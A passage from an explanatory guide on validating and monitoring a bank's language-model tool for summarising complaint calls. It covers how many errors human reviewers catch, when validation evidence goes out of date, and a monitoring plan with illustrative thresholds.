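Looking for a weapon in an X-ray image is a different task from reading a letter, so these studies don't show how many errors bank staff would miss. The experiment in which physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts is closer to what bank staff do. Errors were fairly common in that experiment, appearing in 4 of the 18 drafts. Bank staff could miss a larger share if only one draft in a hundred contains an error.

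If rarer errors are harder to catch, improving a tool helps customers less than the bank might expect. Suppose a tool makes 100 serious errors a month and reviewers catch 60, leaving 40. A new version makes 50, but the reviewers have relaxed and catch 15, leaving 35. The tool makes half as many errors, but the number that reach customers falls by only an eighth.

Human review can justify approving a tool that would otherwise fail. If a tool makes serious errors in 3% of letters and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, 1.2% of the letters that go out will contain a serious error. For the bank to rely on this review, the reviewers need the source, enough time to use it, and the authority to change the result. The bank also has to measure the catch rate with seeded errors.

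The complaint-call tool only partly meets these conditions. A handler who reads just the summary can't see what it omits, so her reading is a weak check. Playing the recording before a rejection is a useful check only if she listens for what the summary left out. A drafted letter is easier to review if the handler has just decided the amount herself and only has to compare it with the draft.

Breeden suggests having a second language model check outputs against a list of specific statements that should be true, then sending the doubtful ones to a person. Suppose 20 of 2,000 summaries contain a serious error, and the second model flags 15 of those and 5% of the other 1,980. A reviewer would get 114 summaries, and about one in eight would have a serious error, compared with one in a hundred across all the summaries. That should help the reviewer stay attentive, but nobody would look at the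 other five faulty summaries. The bank should therefore also send the reviewer some unflagged summaries.

Breeden also points out that call-centre staff give customers wrong information surprisingly often. A bank that expects the tool to be perfect may keep a manual process that is worse than the tool, which is a good reason to measure the errors in call takers' notes too.

### Why the evidence expires

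Validation results apply to the combination of model, instructions, calls and handlers that the validator tested, so the approval in the example covers only version 3.2.

The trial at the Australian regulator ASIC shows what happens when people forget such limits. Staff summaries scored 61 points out of 75, and Llama2-70B's scored 35. Amazon Web Services ran the trial in January and February 2024 on public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. According to Information Age (2024), the testers spent only one week adjusting the model and its instructions.

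The report on the trial warned that it had tested "one particular AI model" at "one point in time", and that several promising models had come out during the trial. Johnson (2024) quoted this warning in September, about half a year after the test, but under a headline about AI in general, *Government test shows humans far outperforming AI*. The full headline added that humans did better "because they understand the task better", which the scores alone couldn't establish.

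The result was a good reason for ASIC not to use that tool on those documents. It was already weak evidence about the models available that September. But ASIC couldn't assume that a newer model would pass, so it would have to run the test again.

Breeden argues that validation on a single date is necessary but not enough, partly because language models keep learning from new data. A tool like this one usually doesn't, because a fixed version of a model doesn't learn from the calls it summarises, although the supplier may replace it. The evidence can also go out of date while the model stays the same, if the mix of calls changes. If difficult calls rose from 10% to 30% of the total, the estimated rate of serious errors across all summaries would rise from about 1.2% to 1.8%.

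Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend testing the implementation again after any change to the model, its data source or the system it runs on. The validator doesn't have to repeat everything each time:

| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| New model version or new instructions | Source check first, then the preference study and decision test |
| New transcription software, product or type of caller | Source check on the affected calls, then a decision test if the errors have changed |
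| New compensation policy | Key-fact lists, source check and decision test |
| New handlers, or handlers who have grown used to the tool | Decision test and seeded errors |

A policy change is easy to overlook because it doesn't involve the software. If the bank starts to compensate customers for time off work, a summary that omits a customer's time off becomes seriously wrong, although it would have passed before the change.

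### A monitoring plan

Monitoring is meant to detect changes that nobody announced. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say that a monitoring plan needs a suitable frequency, clear measures and thresholds, guidance on combining the measures, and steps to take when results are poor. Morrison Foerster notes that thresholds under the OCC's framework may depend on a tool's potential consequences and how quickly it changes.

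For the complaint-call tool, the plan might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Check | Sample | Frequency | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of ordinary calls against the recordings | 100 | Monthly | 4 serious errors in a month, or 7 in a quarter |
| Key facts in new summaries of a fixed set of old calls | 200 calls | Weekly, by software | Share of facts included falls by 3 points |
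| Difficult calls as a share of the total | All calls | Monthly | Above 15% |
| Rejections where nobody played the recording | All rejections | Monthly | Above 5% |
| Seeded errors in cases where handlers must play the recording | 60 | Quarterly | Fewer than 40 caught |
| Complaints decided once from the summary and once from the recording | 100 | Every six months | Offers differ by $50 or more in over 20 |

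The first check takes about 37 hours of listening a month. If the true error rate stays at 5 in 600, each of its two triggers will go off by chance about 1% of the time. If the rate jumps to 5%, the monthly trigger has about a 74% chance of detecting it in the first month. The monthly trigger is less likely to detect a rise to 3%, because it uses only 100 summaries, but the quarterly trigger has about an 80% chance of doing so.

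The weekly check is mainly meant to catch a supplier's unannounced update. The wording of the summaries will vary from week to week even if nothing has changed, so the software should count key facts rather than compare texts. The validator should not share the 200 calls with the developers.

When a trigger goes off, the validator should first look for a simple explanation, such as a reviewer who applied last year's policy. If the validator finds none within two weeks, the bank should start a new validation of whichever claims the result puts in doubt. It should also start one before adopting a new model version, and before the approval ends on 30 June even if no trigger has gone off. A single summary that leads the bank to reject a valid claim from someone about to lose her home should prompt an immediate investigation, whatever the monthly count.

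The bank also has to be able to stop using the tool. Breeden warns that organisations tend to keep a malfunctioning system running when they have nothing to replace it with. If call takers have stopped writing notes, handlers would have to play every recording, which would need about five full-time staff. The bank could avoid this by having call takers write notes on one call in ten. That would keep them in practice and give the validator recent notes to compare with the summaries.
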